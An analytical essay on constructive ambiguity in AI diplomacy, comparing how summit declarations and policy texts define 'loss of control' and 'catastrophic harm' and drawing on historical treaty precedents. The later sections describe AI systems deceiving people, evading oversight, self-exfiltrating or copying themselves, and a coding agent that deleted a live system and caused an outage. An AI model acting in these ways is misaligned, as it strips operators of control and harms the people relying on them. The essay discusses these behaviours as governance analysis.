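# Constructive ambiguity in AI diplomacy: "loss of control" and "catastrophic harm"

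## What constructive ambiguity is and where AI diplomacy uses it

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which does not define that phrase.

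Constructive ambiguity is the deliberate use of unclear wording so that parties who disagree about what an agreement should require can still agree on its text. *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking*, from CIE, an educational centre on Israel, adds that each side accepts the wording without giving up its earlier position. Each party then interprets the shared term in its own way. Anyone can see that a phrase is unclear by reading it, but showing that the negotiators intended it to be unclear requires evidence of what happened in the negotiations.

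People usually credit the phrase "constructive ambiguity" to Henry Kissinger, US Secretary of State from 1973 to 1977. Michael Byers (2021), in *Still agreeing to disagree*, says only that it is "generally attributed" to him, and it is safer to treat Kissinger's authorship as a convention than as a documented first use. Time's *The Uses and Abuses of Ambiguity* applied the phrase to the Camp David accords of 1978, which let Israel and Egypt each proclaim agreement while interpreting the words differently.

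### Ambiguous, vague or merely general

A term is ambiguous, in the narrow sense, when it has two or more distinct meanings. The Bletchley signatories wrote of "unintended issues of control", which can mean that a system does something its operator did not ask for, as faulty software does every day. It can also mean that people can no longer correct or stop the system. A government that has the first meaning in mind has conceded a problem of product quality, while another signatory may think both have conceded that people could become unable to correct or stop an AI system.

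A vague term, unlike an ambiguous one, has a single rough meaning but no clear boundary. "Catastrophic" is vague. An engineered pandemic that killed millions would clearly qualify, and a chatbot giving out the wrong train time clearly would not. But two officials who understood the word in the same way could still disagree about whether it covered an AI-assisted cyberattack that closed one region's hospitals for a week.

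Some wording is general rather than ambiguous or vague. The Bletchley signatories resolved to cooperate through "existing international fora", a phrase that covers the United Nations and many other bodies. It leaves the choice of forum open but does not create competing interpretations. To clarify a text, drafters would need to choose a meaning for an ambiguous term, set a threshold for a vague one, and add detail to a general one.

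Writers on diplomacy seldom distinguish between these. Byers, in his 2021 article, includes redundancies, contradictions and imprecisions among the ambiguities he studies. Dražen Pehar's *Diplomatic Ambiguity* (2005) uses a stricter definition, in which an ambiguity is a pattern of language that could carry incompatible meanings, where the reader knows the possible meanings but cannot tell which one applies. Because these meanings are only potential, an ambiguity is neither nonsense nor a contradiction. Context often shows which meaning applies, so anyone who calls a clause ambiguous is also claiming that neither the rest of the text nor what is known about its drafters settles the question. On Pehar's account, an ambiguity is diplomatic when it occurs in an important place in a diplomatic document and serves a purpose there, typically by letting each party adopt a different meaning.

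### Unclear texts and unclear intentions

Governments also keep their own plans unclear, which is usually called strategic ambiguity. The best-known case is American policy on Taiwan. The United States has long avoided a firm commitment either to defend the island against a Chinese attack or to stay out. A government can practise strategic ambiguity without a shared text or another party's consent.

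YaleGlobal describes this kind of ambiguity as "intentional lack of clarity about one's goals and plans" and contrasts it with a moderately ambiguous deal that all sides accept to end their talks and avoid escalation. It advises practitioners to be ambiguous together with their counterparts rather than alone. One of its examples in favour of joint ambiguity is the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine, which later collapsed.

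In AI policy, a state can also be ambiguous on its own. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, examines South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", middle powers with real technical capacity that sit between the United States and China. She argues that such states may delay commitments on purpose, because an early choice of standards or suppliers could lock them out of the other camp's technology. This delay leaves their partners unsure what their policy is, whereas constructive ambiguity produces a clause that two governments read differently.

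### How to tell deliberate ambiguity from an accident

A lot of unclear wording is unintentional. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Byers (2004) calls such ambiguity almost inevitable because delegates have to reconcile widely divergent interests under severe time limits. Translation adds more ambiguity because one language may lack an equivalent for another's term, as Tarasova notes in a thesis on multilingual treaties. Sometimes the negotiators also don't know enough about the subject to be precise.

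The Rambouillet talks of early 1999 provide good evidence that an ambiguity was intentional. Kosovo was then a province of Yugoslavia; its Albanian majority wanted independence, and the Serbian side wanted to keep the territory. Pehar follows one clause through the drafts. The initial version provided for an international assessment of the agreement after three years. The Serbian delegation proposed that any additional measures should need the consent of all signatories, while the Kosovo Albanians wanted a referendum on independence. The mediators, led by the United States, then wrote that an international meeting would settle on a mechanism for Kosovo's final status "on the basis of the will of the people", among other considerations. The Kosovo Albanians asked for the word "referendum" and for "explicit will", but the mediators refused both.

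Both delegations knew the clause was ambiguous. On 23 February the Kosovo Albanians declared that they took it to promise a referendum. On 8 March the European Union's mediator, Wolfgang Petritsch, discussed the clause with Serbia's president, Milan Milutinović. By his own later account, Petritsch explained that the drafters had deliberately left important passages open to interpretation, to do justice to two mutually exclusive positions. He even suggested that the Serbs set out their reading in a side letter.

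The record contains successive drafts, rejected wording, a negotiator's admission and a rival reading announced at the time. The drafts and rejected wording are the hardest evidence to dismiss because they date from before anyone knew how the dispute would end. A negotiator's later account is useful, but the negotiator has a reputation to protect. A rival reading announced at or just before a text's adoption shows that the parties knew their interpretations differed, while one announced years later shows only that they disagree now.

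Byers makes a similar case, with weaker evidence, about Security Council Resolution 1441 of November 2002, on Iraq's weapons. The Council warned Iraq of "serious consequences" and committed to meet and "consider" any failure to comply. The United States and Britain later argued that this was enough to revive an older authorization to use force, and France and Russia disagreed. The British government pointed out that some members had proposed requiring a further Council decision and that the Council had not adopted the proposal. But the resolution lacks "all necessary means", the customary formula for authorizing force. Byers infers that governments that negotiated for eight weeks and still ruled out neither argument knew they were leaving the question open. He supports the inference with a second-hand press report that France's ambassador in Washington advised the Americans, before the war,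 to drop their attempt at a second resolution, because without one the war's legality would merely be unclear.

An apparent translation error can be deliberate. Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, calls in English for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" and in French for withdrawal from *the* occupied territories. According to the French jurist Guy de Lacharrière, whom Byers cites, the resolution could be adopted only with this discrepancy, because some delegates would accept only the English version and others only the French.

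### What the evidence shows for AI texts

The British government published the Bletchley Declaration without its drafts. Without drafts, rejected definitions or negotiators' accounts, the wording is the only evidence that the ambiguity was intentional, and it is partial evidence. The signatories wrote that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and they left room for each country to classify risks for itself, so they plainly expected to apply the text differently. This does not show that anyone proposed a definition of "catastrophic" and that somebody else struck it out.

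Ignorance is also a more serious alternative explanation for the undefined terms here than it was at Rambouillet, where all sides understood the term "referendum". The same declaration describes the capabilities of frontier models as "not fully understood" and therefore hard to predict. Tran goes further and argues that governments cannot reach stable agreement on what counts as safe because even developers only partly understand their models. A negotiator in 2023 might have left "issues of control" undefined simply because no definition was ready. Probably some delegations wanted the ambiguity and others had no definition to offer. On this evidence it is fair to call the Bletchley terms undefined, and it is reasonable, though not proven, to call them constructively ambiguous.

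The UN talks on autonomous weapons leave a fuller written record, because the chair circulates successive drafts and governments submit papers explaining the wording they want.

### Who decides what the words mean

Pehar is more interested in how an ambiguity affects the parties after they have accepted it. He reconstructs what he calls the power-centric view from scattered remarks by earlier writers, including François de Callières, who published a treatise on negotiation in 1716. In the simplest case, one party notices the ambiguity, while the other sees only one meaning and signs. The first party then insists on the meaning the other overlooked, and the other cannot prove it wrong because the text supports both. Argument about the wording stops, and the parties' relative power decides the dispute. The strategist Fred Iklé gave roughly this explanation of Soviet conduct in Poland after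 the 1945 Yalta conference.

Pehar objects that this mechanism depends on somebody failing to recognise an ambiguity and respond to it sensibly, which is a poor assumption to make about diplomats in general. He prefers a dialogical view, in which rival readings rest on rival beliefs, so an ambiguity disappears only when the parties argue their way to shared beliefs, which may take a long time. This view fits AI rather well, because whether people could lose control of an advanced system is partly a factual question, and governments that came to agree on the answer would find the wording easier to settle.

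But Pehar's own example also supports the opposite conclusion. The Serbian negotiators at Rambouillet saw both readings. They also saw that one clause made the head of an international mission the final authority on the civilian parts of the agreement, and they had good reason to expect him to rule against them. The psychologist Herbert Kelman, whom Pehar quotes, made a similar point about the 1993 Oslo accord between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization: the stronger party is better placed to resolve an ambiguity in its own favour. This can be true even when the weaker party understands both readings. Pehar concludes that a dialogical approach would surely have changed the outcome of the talks, but this is conjecture, and he offers little to support it.

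Who can settle a dispute over meaning depends a good deal on the kind of document. States that join a treaty consent to be bound under international law, often by signing and then ratifying it. Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out rules for interpreting treaties, though Pehar considers these rules ambiguous too. The parties may also give a court or tribunal the power to choose between readings. But a document can have legal force without any court to interpret it, and Byers points out that no international court had jurisdiction over the dispute about Resolution 1441.

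A political declaration is a text that governments agree word for word without taking on a legal duty. The Bletchley signatories use non-binding verbs such as "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and they promise to act "as appropriate". A government that disregards such a text may damage its reputation, but nobody can take it to court. Two incompatible readings can therefore persist for years, because nothing forces governments to choose between them.

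A readout is looser still because it is one government's published account of a meeting, and the other side has not approved its wording. When two readouts differ, the cause may be a disagreement, a translation or a press officer's choice of words, and there may be no agreed text to interpret. The United States and China each described in their own words the AI incident channel that they agreed to set up in September 2026.

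Texts in AI diplomacy vary in kind and in who signs them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

| Text | Date | Key term | United States | China |
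|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "issues of control" | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | "severe risks" | Yes | No |
| Biden–Xi readouts, Lima | November 2024 | "human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in its own readout | Yes, in its own readout |
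| Paris AI Action Summit statement | February 2025 | "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | No | Yes |
| New Delhi AI Impact Summit declaration | February 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | Yes | Yes |
| US and Chinese statements on AI talks | September 2026 | AI "incident" | Yes, in its own statement | Yes, in its own statement |

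## Why rivals sign a vague text rather than a precise one

Suppose two governments, A and B, want to promise to warn each other when one of them loses control of an AI system. A wants the duty to cover any system that acts outside its instructions, so that it hears of accidents early. B wants it to cover only a system that nobody can shut down, because a wider duty would reveal its laboratories' ordinary failures to a rival. Each government rejects the other's definition. They can either give up on a text or agree to one that leaves "serious loss of control" undefined.

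By this stage each government is choosing between the vague phrase and no agreement, because neither will sign the other's preferred definition. Byers describes the Security Council's position in November 2002 in the same way, as a choice between an ambiguous resolution and no resolution. In a hypothetical example, government A's definition is worth 6 to A and −2 to B, government B's definition is worth 6 to B and −2 to A, and failure to agree is worth 0 to both. Each government will reject the other's definition, but both will sign a vague text worth 1 to each.

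A could offer B a trade concession in return for accepting A's definition. If the concession took 4 from A and gave 4 to B, each would end up with 2, which is better than what they get from the vague text. Klabbers (2025) explains when this is likely to work in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, a set of lectures on treaty law. Drawing on the legal theorist Samantha Besson, he separates disagreements about interests, which parties can often settle with compensation, from disagreements about principle, where compromise is much harder. If B worries only about the cost of reporting, A can compensate it. If B believes that no foreign government has a right to know what happens in its laboratories, A has little to offer, and the vague phrase becomes more attractive.

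The 1979 International Convention Against the Taking of Hostages was adopted three years after Israeli commandos freed hostages from Entebbe airport in Uganda. In the talks, developed states wanted wide scope to protect their own nationals and strict duties of cooperation for developing states. Developing states feared military interventions presented as rescues. According to Byers, the final text reaffirms the principles of the UN Charter in general terms and neither grants nor denies a right to free hostages by force on another state's territory. The drafting committee avoided the subject of Entebbe to keep the talks from breaking down, which let its members agree on a convention against hostage-taking and postpone the argument about rescues.

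### What the signatories gain and what they risk

Ambiguity can also help governments at home. Byers notes that when negotiators are evenly matched, an ambiguous text lets every delegation claim victory to its government and its public. A losing delegation can also press for unclear wording to reduce its loss. In Britain in 2002, polls indicated that voters cared a great deal about whether a war in Iraq would be legal, and the ambiguous UN resolution on Iraq allowed the government to argue that using force was at least not demonstrably illegal.

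Negotiations can also show a domestic or foreign public that a government is interested in a peaceful solution, even when nobody expects an agreement, as New Paradigms Forum's *International Negotiations* points out. Similarly, a joint text on AI can show companies and smaller states that two rivals both take a hazard seriously, although it does not show that they have the same hazard in mind. Troitskiy, in *When is 'Enough' Enough*, argues that ambiguity can help negotiators conclude their talks, and counts the Iran nuclear deal among his cases. RealClearWorld's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* (2018) adds that ambiguous agreements that calm a conflict let the parties conserve resources and status.

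The benefits of a continuing forum take longer to appear. Byers quotes the lawyer Richard Bilder, who thought a written agreement could establish an institutional framework in which the parties might reach a more genuine agreement over time. Time to learn is probably more valuable in AI than in most subjects, because evidence about whether people can keep control of advanced systems is still arriving. But Bilder also warned that if parties put off agreeing altogether, their divergent interests may become more apparent and their positions may harden, until they cannot agree even on an equivocal text. New evidence might therefore bring A and B to the same view of the danger, or it might show each of them how much it would lose by accepting the other's definition.

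The main risk of a vague text is the dispute it postpones. According to Pehar, Iklé (*How Nations Negotiate*) believed that the ambiguity at Yalta both covered up a deliberate Soviet violation in Poland and inhibited the American government from opposing the takeover more forcefully. On this account, the injured party loses what it expected and finds it harder to accuse the other side of a breach. That party may still have known the text was ambiguous when it signed. Averell Harriman, a close aide to Roosevelt, later claimed that the president had noticed the ambiguities at Yalta and did not mind them as long as he could interpret them his own way.

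Including an unresolved dispute in a treaty can also give one side an advantage in later talks. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property lets states exclude plants from patents, but requires them to protect plant varieties through patents or another effective system, and provides for a review after four years. Byers thinks the contradiction was intentional and considers it a success for the states that wanted plant patents, because the treaty as a whole aims at strict intellectual property rules and later talks would start from that aim. In AI diplomacy, a government that wants strict controls might gain a similar advantage from the words "catastrophic harm" in a preamble, even if they are undefined.

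False reassurance mostly harms people who took no part in the negotiations. Legislators who hear that the leading AI powers have agreed to prevent catastrophic harm may feel less need for rules of their own, although nobody has promised anything specific. The legal scholar Thomas Franck, whom Pehar cites, argued that an unclear rule also puts less pressure on states to comply, because they can easily justify ignoring it.

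### A model of the decision to sign

A simple formula puts these gains and risks together. A state signs if

b + q[cG − (1 − c)L] > 0.

Here b is the immediate benefit of signing, such as credit at home and a continuing forum, and q is the chance that the parties must later settle what the term means. That chance is largely a matter of whether any duty or inspection depends on the term. If they must settle it, c is the chance that they agree, G is the gain from agreeing, and L is the loss if relations break down instead. Refusing to sign is worth zero.

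All the numbers that follow are invented. Let b = 3, G = 5 and L = 6. If q = 0.9, the expected value of signing is 3 + 0.9(11c − 6), which is positive only if c exceeds about 0.24. If q = 0.5, it is 5.5c, which is positive for any c above zero. In the second case the immediate benefit fully offsets the expected loss, so even a state that thinks agreement very unlikely has a reason to sign. This table gives the expected value of signing.

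| Chance that the term must be settled | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9 | −1.41 | 0.57 | 5.52 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.65 | 4.40 |

The two sides need not agree about c. Suppose that q is 0.9, that A puts c at 0.8 because it expects B to accept the broad reading, and that B puts c at 0.3. Both will sign, but if c is really 0.1, both will be worse off on average than if they had refused. Two governments that each expect the other to give way will sign readily, but they will find it hard to agree later on what the term means.

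If B's estimate were 0.2, signing would be worth −0.42 to it and it would refuse. A might mistake the refusal for bad faith when B is only more pessimistic. A could persuade B to sign by slightly increasing the immediate benefit, or by lowering q below about 0.79, for instance by removing a duty that depended on the term. Drafters seeking signatures tend to weaken a text partly because a pessimistic government can more easily accept a vague term when little depends on it.

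States with different estimates of c also disagree about when to define the term. With these numbers, a state gains from having to settle the term if it puts c above about 0.55 and loses if it puts c lower. So A, at 0.8, will press for definitions soon after the signing, while B, at 0.3, will call the discussion premature. They can disagree about the timetable before either has said anything new about what the term means.

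The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice. It gives every agreed settlement the same value, but A would much prefer one that adopts its own reading, and a powerful state may expect to get it. It treats q and c as fixed, although both can change as AI systems develop. It also counts only the signatories' gains and losses, so both governments can benefit from signing a text whose false reassurance leaves everyone else worse off.

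### Vague messages and incomplete contracts

Theorists have struggled to find cases in which vague language works better than precise language between people who want the same thing. *Strategic Vagueness, and appropriate contexts*, by De Jaegher and van Rooij, reviews explanations from game theory that all assume a conflict of interest between speaker and listener, a condition that diplomacy between rivals easily meets.

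*Intentional Vagueness*, by the economists Blume and Board (2008), contains one such model. A sender knows whether the state of the world is 0 or 1 and sends a message anywhere between those values. The receiver sees the message only after random error has been added, and then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to match the state, but the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. The sender could be a government that knows whether a hazard in its laboratories is mild (0) or severe (1), and that always wants its partner to react more strongly than the partner would choose to. Blume and Board call a language vague when the same message is not always interpreted the same way, which is a looser sense of the word than the one that applies to "catastrophic".

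When language is precise, a bias above one half makes communication impossible. A sender facing a mild hazard wants the receiver to respond as if the hazard were severe, so it exaggerates. The receiver expects this and ignores the message. Vague language moderates the receiver's response to any message, so the sender gains less by exaggerating. Some information can then get through, provided that the receiver's initial probability for a severe hazard is higher than the bias.

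The sender also adds vagueness deliberately. In one of Blume and Board's examples, the bias is 0.5, the initial probability of the high state is 0.75 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. A sender in the low state then sends 0.26, although 0 would identify that state more clearly. In the equilibria that survive small disturbances, this deliberate vagueness grows with the conflict between the two sides. Wood's *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness* (2022) provides some experimental evidence, from a game of this general type, that vagueness can help. When senders could choose between precise and imprecise messages, they were more accurate overall, and receivers trusted them more, than when only precise messages were available.

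These results fit the talking stage of a negotiation, when each delegation privately knows what it would refuse. They help explain why delegations with more to hide speak less clearly. In the models, however, one party speaks and the other acts, so the results do not explain why two governments would both sign the same unclear sentence.

A contract is incomplete when it does not specify what the parties must do in every situation, often because nobody can foresee them all. Benson's *Constructing International Security* applies this idea to military alliances and adds that states leave many commitments open on purpose. Benson counts 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to allies. In 74 of them the signatories promised to defend an ally whatever happened, and in 139 they promised to do so only if an outsider started the conflict. The other 46, about 18 per cent, did not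 automatically oblige the signatories to fight. Even allies sometimes prefer an open commitment, but they spelled out the obligation in most of these treaties.

Benson's main example is the 1954 treaty between the United States and the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan. The United States agreed to defend Taiwan, the Pescadores islands and "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". The last phrase left open whether it would defend the small islands just off the Chinese mainland, which Communist forces were shelling. Officials in Washington feared that a firm promise would let the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, draw them into a war with mainland China. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the consequences. A precise AI threshold could create a related problem, because a laboratory would know exactly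 how far it can go before a duty applies. But the treaty's ambiguity served mainly to restrain an ally rather than to get a rival to sign.

When firms leave a gap in a contract, they can sometimes ask a court to fill it. States usually have to negotiate again with each other, so the value of an incomplete agreement between them depends heavily on how hard that is.

### Agreeing on an action without agreeing on the reasons

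A and B could also work around their disagreement by promising to call each other within 24 hours whenever an AI system copies itself onto computers that its developer does not control. A might regard such copying as the first stage of losing control, and B might regard it as an ordinary security breach, but both would know when to call. If they instead promised to call after a "serious loss of control", they might disagree during an incident about whether anyone had to.

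The telephone promise is what the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in a legal controversy agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Negotiators who use constructive ambiguity instead resolve a disagreement about a particular case by choosing a more abstract phrase that covers both positions.

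Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also applies the term "incompletely theorized agreement" to agreements on abstract formulations such as freedom of speech. He considers such agreements crucial to the making of constitutions. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) quotes his example that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. A declaration against "catastrophic harm" would count as an incompletely theorized agreement in this wider sense, even if its signatories agreed on no action.

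Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea into AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They wanted researchers who worry mainly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with those who worry mainly about much more advanced future systems. They argue that an incompletely theorized agreement is appropriate when the underlying disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups could support norms for publishing AI research that others might misuse, even though one group might be worried about criminals and misinformation and the other about the long-term danger of developing advanced AI in the open. A joint proposal would present policymakers with a united front, and it could last longer because it would not depend on a particular forecast of AI progress.

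Stix and Maas admit that such agreements can be brittle, because the parties have not worked out where their agreement ends. Signing too early might also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They warn most strongly about agreements that stop at broad principles, such as a promise of "responsible AI development". They call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because it discourages open argument about the principles without producing any concrete policy. The warning applies fully to an undefined "loss of control" clause, so their article offers little support for constructive ambiguity.

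### From research communities to rival states

Stix and Maas's two conditions also seem to hold between governments. States disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, nobody can settle the question soon, and the technology is advancing quickly. But Stix and Maas concede that others may dispute their view that the matter is urgent, and a government that expects to gain from delay has a motive to dispute it.

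The larger difficulty is that they write about people who, on their account, share the aim of responsible AI policy. Researchers who jointly recommend a safety test are asking someone else to carry it out. If one of them changes her mind, the others lose an ally. Governments have to carry out the policy themselves. If one promises to pause training a powerful system and secretly continues, its rival may lose a military or commercial lead. A government therefore needs to know what its rival is doing as well as what its rival supports.

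Another difference is that Sunstein's theory, as Klabbers notes, concerns judges rather than law-makers. A judge has to decide the case in front of her, so agreement among judges always produces a result. Diplomats can stop once they have agreed on a text, and nothing forces them to move from its abstract phrases to particular actions.

Stix and Maas offer evidence that states can cooperate in this way. They credit incompletely theorized agreements with helping to make possible the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The declaration is a good precedent for agreement across deep philosophical differences, but a weaker one for rivals in AI, because no government's security depended on whether another kept to it. Their missile defence example is closer to the AI case. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of technical and social scientists opposed anti-ballistic missile systems. They largely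 agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with Soviet scientists and American officials. Stix and Maas believe that this work helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. If they are right, researchers in rival countries can agree on an action first and then persuade their governments, though in that case it took years.

When governments deal directly with each other, the argument applies best to actions that each would want to take even if it doubted the other. A warning that a self-copying system has reached foreign networks can help the government that sends it, because foreign operators can then help contain the system. A joint limit on training is harder because each government would lose by complying alone, so the two could agree on every detail and still refuse to sign without verification.

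## What "loss of control" can mean

Loss of control of AI, in the broadest sense, means that people can no longer effectively manage, direct or intervene in what an AI system does. Other industries used the phrase first. Car safety regulators use it for a skid, and in the nuclear industry it can mean either a runaway chain reaction or missing nuclear fuel. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, surveyed these uses and found that none would carry over to AI. They also found no agreed definition within AI, although several laws and bills, including California's SB 53, already use the term.

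Six recent definitions of "loss of control" show the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from a scientific review backed by 29 governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies the term to general-purpose systems that operate outside anyone's control when "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers are Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, applies it to advanced systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A 2025 statement issued in Shanghai by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, adds a condition of severity by describing systems outside anyone's control as "posing catastrophic and existential risks".

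The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) helps companies comply with the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary. The code defines loss of control as covering risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A 2025 report on emergency preparedness from RAND, an American research institute, uses the term for situations where human oversight is too weak to restrain a general-purpose AI acting on its own, with unintended and "potentially catastrophic" results. The longest definition is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. The bill lists several kinds of behaviour, any one of which meets the definition, including acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended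 scope and subverting shutdown.

Chinese and American specialists worked on the Singapore text, with contributors from Tsinghua University, Huawei, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. They took part as individuals, so their shared wording doesn't commit either government.

### Whether control can be regained

The previous edition of the Safety Report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), required "no clear path to regaining control", whereas the 2026 edition requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". These tests can give different answers. Suppose a system has copied itself into most of a country's data centres, and cutting their power for a week would certainly stop it. A strict reader of the 2025 wording could deny that this is loss of control, because there is a clear path to regaining it, but the 2026 wording covers the case because the shutdown would be extremely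 costly. Now suppose engineers have no idea how to stop a system, then discover a day later that one simple command does it. They had no clear path for that day, as the 2025 wording requires, but regaining control turned out to be neither extremely costly nor impossible, so the 2026 wording is not met.

The Singapore Consensus still used the "no clear path" wording in July 2026, five months after the Safety Report changed its own. Nothing suggests that the Consensus rejected the change, but a government arguing about a particular incident can now choose between two respectable definitions.

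"Extremely costly" is also vague, since the Safety Report gives no figure and does not specify who must bear the cost. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, nevertheless bases an emergency plan on the term. He argues that if regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need plans to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. If it would be impossible, a response plan is no use, so they should invest beforehand in physical safeguards that keep recovery possible. For recoverable cases, he recommends a planned escalation of measures when a system is working against its operators, and automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, when the cause is an accident, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow.

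Gruetzemacher believes that the 2026 definition covers only events that pose a catastrophic or existential risk, but the Safety Report describes loss-of-control scenarios as varying in severity. Its predecessor, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), states more explicitly that an irreversible loss of control of some systems is "not necessarily catastrophic". An example would be a program that nobody could delete but that only copied a harmless picture from one computer to another. A declaration that warned of "loss of control and catastrophic harm" could therefore be describing a single danger or two separate ones.

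The EU Code, the RAND report and the Senate bill do not require a loss of control to be irreversible. If an operator loses control of a system for ten minutes and then switches it off, the incident could count as a loss of control under any of the three.

### How capable the system must be

Some writers reserve "loss of control" for systems more intelligent than people. The Gladstone Action Plan of 2024, quoted by Stix and colleagues, describes a future system so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The Singapore Consensus of 2025 mentioned "advanced AI systems such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people). The 2026 edition dropped the reference to AGI, so its definition is easier to apply to existing systems.

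The Senate bill's definition of loss of control refers to "an artificial intelligence system" and sets no minimum capability. A self-driving car that ignored its route could in principle fit that definition, whereas the Singapore document excludes self-driving cars and other narrow systems. But the bill's duties cover only advanced systems, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the EU Code, "model" means a general-purpose model with systemic risk, roughly one of the most capable on the market.

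The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets no minimum level of intelligence in its definition of loss of control, but it lists abilities that a system would probably need. These include planning and acting without help, deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested, evading oversight and copying itself to new computers. In February 2026, the report concluded that current systems showed early signs of these abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. It also says that experts disagree on which combination would be enough. If an agreement made capability part of the definition, a government could answer a complaint about an incident by arguing that the system was not capable enough for the definition to apply.

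### Control, oversight and gradual surrender

Oversight means being able to see and judge what a system is doing, and control means being able to change what it does. If a laboratory leaves a system running over a weekend and nobody reads its logs, oversight has lapsed, but anyone with the right password can still stop it. Engineers who watch a system misbehave and cannot stop it have oversight without control. RAND's definition depends on a failure of oversight, while the EU Code's depends on whether people can direct, modify or shut down the model.

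Oversight can also weaken without the AI doing anything to evade it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists in AI, intelligence and security about how outsiders might detect loss of control. It found that as AI agents prove useful, operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, which the paper describes as working as designed, was given a routine bug to fix. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

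The same authors wrote in June 2026 that nobody had confirmed a real-world case of loss of control. They also report that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had documented hundreds of real-world incidents, mostly by collecting conversations that users had shared. The two statements are compatible because the observatory records deception and other precursors rather than completed losses of control. Still, an official could quote whichever statement suited an aim of reassuring or alarming the public.

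Researchers distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising it. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* explicitly includes both. It also considers the possibility that people will deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and that AI systems will gradually accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. The Safety Report has a similar definition and acknowledges the passive kind, but its section on loss of control covers only the active kind, and it discusses over-reliance on AI elsewhere.

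Safety engineers have a broader view. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies an accident-analysis method from safety-critical industries. It models a system as a controller that acts on a process and receives feedback through sensors. Control is lost if the process moves outside its safety limits, even if every component worked as its makers intended. Amazon's outage would probably count, although it was over within a day. This approach is useful for preventing accidents, but as a treaty definition it would cover thousands of ordinary failures.

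### Whose control counts

If a criminal gang steals an AI model and runs it, the developer has lost control of the model to the gang. The Safety Report and the Shanghai statement exclude this case, since they cover only systems outside *anyone's* control. The Singapore wording probably excludes it too, because the gang's members are human. The Senate bill refers instead to the rules and intentions of "human designers or operators". The stolen model might break its designers' rules while obeying its new operators, and the bill's "or" suggests that this would count as loss of control.

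If one country's intelligence service stole a copy of a model from another country's leading laboratory, the victim would have good reason to call this a loss of control. The thief could reply, citing the Safety Report, that the model was still under control. The EU Code puts theft in a separate category, the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. "Self" is in brackets because the unauthorised party may be an outsider or the model itself.

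The Safety Report also considers AI systems that someone designs or instructs to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think people should have less control over AI. Such a system starts out under that person's control. It meets the report's definition only when that person can no longer bring it back under control, by which time it may have done most of its damage.

"Loss of control" is therefore ambiguous in the narrow sense, because it can mean that nobody controls the system or that the rightful controller does not. A cost threshold would make "extremely costly" less vague but would not settle who the rightful controller is.

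### Apollo Research's three degrees

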